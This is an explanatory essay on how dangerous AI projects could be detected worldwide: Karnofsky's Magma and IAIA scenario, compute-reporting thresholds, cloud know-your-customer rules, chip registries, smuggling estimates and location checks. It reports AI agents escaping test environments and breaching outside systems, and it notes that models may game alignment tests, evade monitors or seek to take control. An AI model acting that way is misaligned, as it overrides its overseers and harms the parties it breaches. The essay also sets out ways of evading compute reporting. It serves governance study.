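# Global monitoring of AI development: how dangerous projects could be detected anywhere in the world

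## The question Karnofsky asked in 2022

Global monitoring of AI development means tracking who is building powerful AI systems worldwide and how dangerous those systems could become. States already monitor nuclear weapons programs in a similar way, with inspectors, satellites and spies. The case for monitoring AI starts from a worry about races. A company or government that would prefer to go slowly with a risky system may hurry anyway because it cannot tell how far along or how careless its rivals are.

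Building advanced AI takes a great deal of hardware, which a monitor can look for. Developers train a system by having a program work through enormous numbers of examples or tasks and repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine how the system behaves. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the system for far less than it cost to train. The computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialized AI chips, housed by the thousand in data centers that supply them with electricity and cooling. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A chip running constantly at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, and ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25. A project of that size needs a supplier for its chips and a source of electricity, but a thief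 who copies the finished weights doesn't need chips or electricity on that scale.

Holden Karnofsky wrote about monitoring in a series of essays in 2022, when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that he had co-founded. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and any monitor would need to watch it. An undated profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, lists him as a member of technical staff there, working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. He also sat on the board of its rival OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, disclosed that he had a financial stake in both companies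 through his wife, Anthropic's president. These ties matter for reading the 2022 essays, because Karnofsky placed a lot of hope in "cautious" companies staying ahead of incautious ones but left open who decides which companies are cautious.

### Magma's choice

Karnofsky wrote what he called a nearcast. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI will come soon, in a world much like today's, and asks what people should do, rather than predicting when it will come. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating scientific research. Karnofsky thought near-term scenarios were easier to picture than distant ones, and more urgent because they would leave the least time to prepare. He also expected parts of any nearcast to look silly in hindsight, and he thought the real transition would be slower than the one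 in his scenario.

Karnofsky's scenario follows a company called Magma, a name he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within a year. It would train the system, roughly, by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a huge variety of tasks until it gets very good at earning the thumbs up. Magma also has enough of a lead to hold a system back for between six months and two years to work on safety before a competitor is likely to deploy anything comparable.

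Magma has to decide how to use that time. Karnofsky called this the deployment problem: how and when to build and release powerful AI while unsure both how safe it is and how close others are to releasing their own. If Magma goes ahead, it faces action risk, the chance that it has unwittingly trained a system that pursues unintended goals and can eventually take control away from people. If it stops because it thinks the project is too dangerous, it faces inaction risk, the chance that somebody less careful builds the same system and causes the same disaster.

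In a footnote, Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a developer should deploy when the risk of holding back is greater than the risk of going ahead. Magma can study the risk of going ahead in its own laboratory, but the risk of holding back depends on what others are doing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Magma puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it releases now. If it spends six more months on testing, it puts the chance at 5%, or at 30% if a careless rival releases first during those months. Let p be the probability that such a rival exists. Waiting then carries a risk of 5% + 25% × p, so it is safer only while p is below 20%. Without a way to detect rival projects, Magma can only estimate p from rumor and guesswork, and Karnofsky warned that a developer will find it easy to conclude that its own systems are the safer ones and that it should go ahead.

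The same ignorance can lead two careful companies to race. Each would like to slow down but suspects that the other will not. Karnofsky thought this would be nerve-racking even if a safe system took only 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because there could be many developers and any of them might skip the extra work.

### An agency that watches

Karnofsky supplied the missing knowledge through a second hypothetical organization, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks transformative AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. A nonprofit could monitor companies only with their permission and help, but a regulator could require them to cooperate.

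For most of the essay, Karnofsky pictured a flexible agency without fixed rules such as "if X happens, the agency must do Y". It relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has hired the best people, its recommendations are well argued, and governments follow them by default. It can also offer incentives, such as an endorsement that helps a company recruit or persuades data center owners to serve that company first. Governments might also make legal preparations so that they can act quickly on the agency's recommendations. All this assumes that IAIA and Magma mean well and trust each other. Karnofsky called this setup relatively rosy and said the real relationship could turn adversarial.

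Ideally, he wrote, IAIA would know three things about every major AI project:

- how advanced the project is;
- how close it is to transformative or otherwise highly dangerous AI, including AI that at first merely speeds up AI research;
- what alignment measures and safety tests its developers are carrying out, where alignment means getting a system to behave as its makers intend.

The word "every" means that an agency also has to know a project exists before it can ask about it. Monitoring by permission is weak here, because the companies that agree to it will tend to be the careful ones, and people running a secret project will not sign up.

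Monitors could also know about a project without knowing how dangerous it is. Karnofsky's essays assume that dangerous AI may be hard to recognize, because training a system not to misbehave might teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it. In 2024 he argued that solid, quantified answers about the risk of AI helping someone produce chemical or biological weapons may not be available until systems that clearly pose that risk already exist. An inspector with full access could therefore report accurately on a company's safety tests and still not know whether the system is safe.

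Karnofsky divided the scenario into three phases without sharp boundaries, and IAIA's job changes from one to the next. In the first, nobody yet has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. IAIA monitors the companies, presses them to test properly and protect their model weights from theft, and shares what they learn about safety.

The second phase begins once Magma has such a system while less cautious developers are still at work. Magma can then use its safe AI to search the data it has access to for signs of misaligned AI at large. IAIA, if it has the authority, can require that "monitor AIs" get access to places where a dangerous system might operate, though Karnofsky admitted that the details could be tough to work out. It can also set a moving standard that requires any system above a certain capability to do at least as well on alignment tests as one trained with the best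 known techniques. States could get access to the most useful AI products in return for letting IAIA monitor, and perhaps shut down, projects on their soil. By the third phase, the danger from misaligned AI is very low. The main remaining danger is that people will use AI that works as intended to seize power. If IAIA's mandate covers this, it might try to broker a compromise that it can enforce among the contenders.

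A finding by IAIA would ordinarily lead to pressure on a company, or to penalties and perhaps a shutdown. But if the agency believed that someone was about to deploy a catastrophic system and that milder steps would fail, Karnofsky thought it might recommend, or order if it had the power, that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. His precedents were nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and also chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. He worried that a clumsy approach to a government might instead lead it to deploy the most advanced AI possible before its rivals did. False alarms would be very harmful under such a scheme, so evidence that might start a military confrontation would have to be far better than evidence that only prompts a call to a company's safety team.

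Karnofsky's 2022 analysis does not explain how IAIA would find any of this out. He wrote that monitoring could raise major policy, logistical and technological challenges, and that he would not go into them. Near the end, he listed preparatory work that people could start immediately, including developing frameworks for monitoring AI projects globally, "technically, logistically, politically", and for judging how dangerous a given system is. He also wanted people with practice in gathering information from several AI companies and distilling it into something that both the companies and governments could use.

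Karnofsky thought work toward something like IAIA should arguably have started already, but he opposed pushing for a regulatory body at that stage because it was unlikely to help until the groundwork was further along. Two years later his position had shifted slightly. One option he listed for lawmakers was government institutes with good staff and limited powers, which might publish nonbinding reports and advisories. Legislators could then strengthen or weaken the institutes, depending partly on how much credibility they earned. Their role would be fairly close to the one IAIA would play through informal legitimacy, but within a single country.

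Karnofsky came closest to a technical proposal in the footnotes, where he suggested that key AI chips could have features that let outsiders monitor their use, or even shut them down in some circumstances. Rival parties could then make deals giving each other access to these features. He compared this to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly unarmed observation planes over their territory. He called the idea speculative and gave it a couple of sentences. Much of the later work on tracking chips and checking compliance with treaties between rival states examines whether something like this can work.

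### From company promises to state surveillance

In December 2022 Karnofsky published a shorter version for a wider audience, "Racing through a minefield". It compares AI developers to racers who all want to be ahead. Anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger everybody. In this analogy, global monitoring means noticing people who are about to step on a mine and stopping them. The essay goes further than the nearcast in describing how such monitoring might come about.

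In Karnofsky's scenario, people first develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous, and the leading companies commit not to build or deploy any system that the tests flag. He modeled this commitment on Google's 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons. Once a company has made such a promise publicly, he argued, it is hard for employees who want to break it to do so. New companies then feel soft pressure to make the same commitment, because refusing puts off potential employees and investors. Eventually, governments write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.

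The last step is surveillance by states, with or without consent. Karnofsky noted that the United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programs without asking them, and may try to stop what it finds with sanctions, cyberwarfare or even military attack. It could treat AI similarly, looking for projects that use huge amounts of compute and have not volunteered information about their safety practices. If a disaster looked imminent, he saw this as one of the main hopes, although governments might then have to act on limited information. He thought reliable enough monitoring could largely neutralize the threat, and partial monitoring could still gain time.

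Several leading developers have since published roughly the kind of promises Karnofsky described in the middle of this sequence, but Anthropic has loosened its own. In February 2026 it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He led the development of the new version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that it would fall behind if it slowed down for safety while others did not, which could leave less responsible developers in the lead. This is the same inaction risk that the hypothetical Magma faced.

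One reason GovAI reported for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher danger threshold, because reaching one triggered very burdensome precautions or even a pause. Any monitor that relies on companies' own reports and attaches penalties to them will have the same problem. One participant in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that these policies had always depended on turning into regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely.

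If the voluntary steps are shaky, the case for monitoring depends more on the nuclear comparison, which holds only in part. A very large training run, like a uranium enrichment plant, needs unusual equipment and a lot of electricity, so a government that monitors compute might learn that a big project exists and perhaps roughly how advanced it is. It would learn almost nothing about safety testing, which leaves no comparable trace outside the building. Karnofsky's trigger reflects this gap. It combines heavy use of compute, which an outsider might detect, with silence about safety, which shows only that the outsider has not been told. A group that steals a finished model's weights can also skip the training run, which is one reason his essays stress security so much.

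A commenter on the essay raised a more basic doubt, that the world seemed to lack the "civilizational adequacy" for competent global monitoring, or even for keeping antitrust law from blocking agreements between companies not to race. Some people who share that pessimism conclude that a single company should get AI right early, before governments become involved. The commenter rejected that conclusion and hoped instead for institutions that make better decisions, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. But the commenter conceded that these might take decades to mature, which could be too late for AI. Karnofsky replied that the timing mismatch was a big problem, and that it is really hard to find a reform that improves all decisions at once. He wanted to work out the specific measures against the largest risks first, and then ask which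 institutions could carry them out.

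## Reporting rules based on computing power, from 2023

From 2023, governments that wanted to know who was building powerful AI mostly chose to measure computing power. The White House issued an order using this approach, and EU negotiators agreed on a law, before *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the case for it at length.

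They argue that chips are easier to monitor and control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are files or ideas that people can copy endlessly. Chips are physical objects, so outsiders have a chance of detecting the thousands that a large training run needs, and suppliers can withhold them from a customer. Chips and their running time are also easy to count. A handful of firms dominate the key steps in making chips, so a government has few companies to deal with.

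Sastry and colleagues suggested several ways to use computing power to monitor AI development: estimating a company's capabilities from public information, requiring developers and cloud companies to report their compute, keeping an international register of chips, and monitoring what chips do without exposing the user's data. The first laws relied mainly on reporting. Sastry and colleagues warned that better algorithms could weaken the approach, that some narrow systems are dangerous without much compute, and that people would have reasons to evade the rules. They also worried about leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and they wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

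### How to tell whether a model crosses the line

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, typically a little shorter than a word. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. They then do about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

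Training a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (released in 2024), on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the American order of 2023, so a developer could have to report the model in the EU but not in the United States.

Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40% of it, would finish training this model in about 104 days. A company that rents out the chips could make that estimate without seeing its customer's code.

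### Who has to report what

| Rule | Compute line | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP for a training run (10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences); 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster | Developers tell the federal government about training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. Owners of clusters give their location and total computing power. |
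| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that they will. They also report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. |
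| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. |

The cluster rule in the American order came closest to what Karnofsky wanted, because the government could have used it to learn where someone could train a huge model before anyone did. A cluster at the threshold has the computing power of about 100,000 chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. But the rule applied only to organizations within reach of American law, so it did not cover a cluster in China owned by a Chinese company.

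The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the order showed that governments can administer compute reporting, but concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. The claim about administration seems too strong, because the system never reached routine reporting.

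The EU's law reaches further abroad because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer selling there has to notify the Commission. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky. Laboratories that keep their models out of Europe do not have to report to the Commission, and neither do military projects.

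SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce training runs. They would report incidents to California, and those with high revenue would also report their own assessments of risk. A laboratory with plenty of investors but no revenue would not have these heavier duties. New York's law largely follows California's, and both states would struggle to enforce their laws against a foreign developer that does no business there.

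Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge can produce information only about the companies that signed.

Another weakness of all the threshold rules is that companies measure their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check the figures or to confirm that a company had disclosed every relevant run. A dishonest developer can therefore conceal a run that crosses the threshold unless someone else has a record of the work.

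### Asking the cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. "Know-your-customer" rules would put similar duties on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers over the internet. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement could have exposed a foreign project if it rented American computers. The department proposed detailed rules, including identity checks, in January 2024, but had not finalized them when Trump revoked the order.

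An obvious way to try to evade such rules is to split up the work. A developer could divide the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run into four consecutive jobs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, each below the EU's threshold, and move the partly trained model from one cloud account to the next. The developer would still have to report the run, because European law counts the cumulative total, but no single provider would see a job over the limit.

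Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect developers who split up a training run to stay below reporting thresholds. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host training runs for the most advanced AI models. Providers already record most of what a regulator would need, such as the hardware a customer reserves, how long the job lasts and how much data goes in and out. If they sent anonymized reports on large jobs to a central body, it could link the parts of a split run. Seferis and Fist also consider customers who spread a single run over several providers at once, or who add fake internet traffic so that training looks like an ordinary service answering users.

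Seferis and Fist aim to make evasion too slow to be worthwhile. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they count a scheme as a success if it forces cheaters to take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. This seems a sensible standard, but the scheme depends on providers in the United States, Europe and China sharing information, which they call the main challenge. It also depends on developers renting their computing power, since a company or government that trains in its own data center has no provider to report it.

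Training spread over distant sites could also become a problem. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used only four servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, orders of magnitude below a frontier run. Seferis and Fist say nobody knows yet whether the methods would work at frontier scale.

### The first tests: Brussels

The Commission soon needed its new powers. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies disclosed the breaches and voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests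 for information.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The companies are now legally required to answer these questions, which are close to those Karnofsky wanted IAIA to ask about safety measures.

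The Commission may not be able to act on the answers. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. They expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

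The dispute matters for monitoring because a dangerous system might do harm while still inside the laboratory. If the lawyers who doubt the law's reach are right, the Commission's powers are weakest during that period.

The breaches had little to do with FLOP counts. The threshold helped determine which companies the Commission could question, but the public learned what had happened because the companies disclosed it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers complain that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was already facing criticism over how slowly it enforces the law and how few resources it devotes to enforcement.

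### A nonprofit inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got much more access inside a company without any legal power. Its work there is the closest thing so far to the private version of IAIA that Karnofsky imagined. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's list of what it could see, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included training compute in each area, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

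METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research, one of the dangers Karnofsky had listed. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were used. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

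Reports on computing power could not have supplied this information. The work also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

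The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the material could help other developers move faster. That's a fair concern if the aim is to avoid a race, but the redactions leave rivals and governments relying on METR's word. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic also treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, so it prefers to keep private even the quantity on which the reporting laws depend.

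The company being watched also decides how much access to give. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

More access wouldn't settle whether the systems are safe, either. Ajeya Cotra of METR warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

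### Is compute still a good sign of danger?

The main objection to thresholds is that a FLOP count was always a rough measure of what a model can do, and it is becoming less accurate as better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 after about 27 months.

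*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in 20 months. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable, while models below it will gain abilities that once required an enormous training run. The threshold should still work best for the first company to reach a new ability, since that company will often have used the most compute. It works less well for later developers, and Karnofsky feared that someone less careful would be among them.

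Developers also now use more of their compute after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Some of this compute goes to additional training, which California's law counts toward its total. The rest goes to inference, which means running the finished model. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference. It cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who listed other ways to get frontier abilities from a training run below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

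*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight, to get a better measure. But although a model has one training total, it can use a different amount of inference on every task, and its users may decide how much. A regulator would have to choose a typical or maximum figure, and either could be wrong. The paper also points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, requires less frequent communication between chips than other training. That makes it easier to spread over several sites, where a monitor looking for one huge cluster might miss it.

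Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, may be the hardest of these problems for a threshold to handle. For example, pre-training a student with 14 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on another 10 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers adds only 8.4 × 10^20, less than a thousandth as much (the token counts are invented). *Scale or Reason?* (2025) mentions as background, not as its own finding, that reinforcement learning at such sizes typically does worse than distillation and costs far more. Its experiments covered only distillation and ordinary fine-tuning, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that a low-cost student can match the best models. Someone also has to train the stronger model first, probably in a run large enough to report.

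Defenders of thresholds reply that they should be used as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. A threshold takes little effort to apply, developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and nearly everyone else is spared the paperwork. Regulators then look more closely at the few models that cross it. *Beyond Training* reports that even researchers who are fairly sympathetic to thresholds want them combined with tests of what a model can do and with monitoring after release. The AI Act already works partly in this way, since crossing its threshold creates only a presumption of risk, which the company can contest.

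This reply deals well with false alarms, because closer evaluation can clear a large but harmless model. It does much less for dangerous models that go undetected. If a distilled or unusually efficient model stays under the threshold, nothing triggers an evaluation unless a regulator hears about the model in some other way. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models but produce many more reports, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. No threshold would catch a developer who crosses it without reporting, so a monitor would have to find that project by looking for its hardware.

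## Tracking chips and finding data centers, from 2025

Monitors can look for unreported projects by tracking AI chips from the factory or by searching for the buildings that hold them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international limit on AI training into three problems: keeping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored data center, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable first, because developers will need less and less hardware to build something dangerous, and small sites are hard to find.

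### From the factory to the data center

Very few companies can make the parts of a leading AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to stacks of fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make large amounts of this "high-bandwidth memory" for leading chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, depends on these suppliers.

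A monitor could therefore start counting chips at a handful of plants. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. A plant that secretly made extra chips would also need extra memory and packaging, so inspectors could look for hidden production by comparing suppliers' records. As a last resort, the parties to an agreement would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible for now because it would be so large and complex.

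A registry run by the United States alone would miss the chips that China makes for itself. These are still a small part of the total. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts Huawei's expected output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. But Epoch AI also expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory to grow by 2028, which would ease one of Huawei's main shortages.

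Chips become harder to follow once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server makers, distributors and a loose network of small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that nobody could follow the full paper trail of every chip. They suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, keep a registry of owners and ask them to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours.

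If a customer has secretly moved 5% of its chips abroad, 60 random requests have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip, whether the customer owns ten thousand chips or a million. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so the extra work should be modest, but the method depends on owners being in the registry and on foreign governments cooperating.

A new registry would also have to deal with chips that companies have already sold. A hidden stockpile of these chips could become more dangerous even as its share of the world's computing power shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, today's chips would make up about an eighth of the world's total computing power after 27 months. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch estimated in 2024, they could by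 then do training that would take about ten times as many chips today.

### Smuggling into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

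Epoch's researchers reached this number in two ways. They added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each might sell. The central estimates were about 530,000 from the legal cases and 700,000 from the market. Their closeness is reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The researchers also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, so they used a range of 10% to 80%.

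For 2024 alone, Epoch estimated 169,000 chips, not far from the median of 140,000 in a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, announced in CNAS (2025).

Discrepancies in trade records are another clue. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States had already asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

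Physical checks can fail too. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, inspectors saw dummy servers with the right labels, while the real machines had already gone to China. A registry of serial numbers therefore needs a way to confirm that a number belongs to a working chip.

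### Checking where a chip is

Modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret key stored in the hardware. Location verification adds a timer:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts the clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the registry, so that another chip can't answer in its place.
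4. The landmark calculates how far away the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets its reply 2 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a 2-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the area further.

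A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still inside the chip and nobody has tampered with the landmark. A slow reply proves little, since network traffic can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The check therefore works best if owners have to show that their chips are close to the declared site, and officials investigate when they can't. Chips in storage or in transit can't reply.

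Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on H100 chips. They estimate that developing the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that determined cheaters could interfere with the timing or the landmarks, so they would combine the check with a registry and follow up suspicious results with video or physical inspections.

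Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). Those chips could have passed every location check. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and that rented chips and those of domestic companies make up most of this.

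A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to address this remote use. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). To enforce the rule, officials need information about the data centers' customers as well as their chips.

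Avellar and Grunewald think ten methods could be ready within about a year, and some of them would help. Exporters could investigate who really owns a buyer and whether its business fits the declared use. Auditors could check how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. The agency has too few staff to do all this, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors, which it doesn't yet do.

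### The dispute over tracking features

In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing software that could verify the location of its chips. Customers can install it to monitor the health of their chips, and it checks location by comparing delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature is coming first to Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Because the software is optional and smugglers have no reason to install it, it will mostly help honest customers show that they have nothing to hide.

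The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks and "periodic" inspections, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that predictable inspections would give cheaters time to prepare.

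Supporters now hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers had not yet decided whether the final defense bill would include the chip measures.

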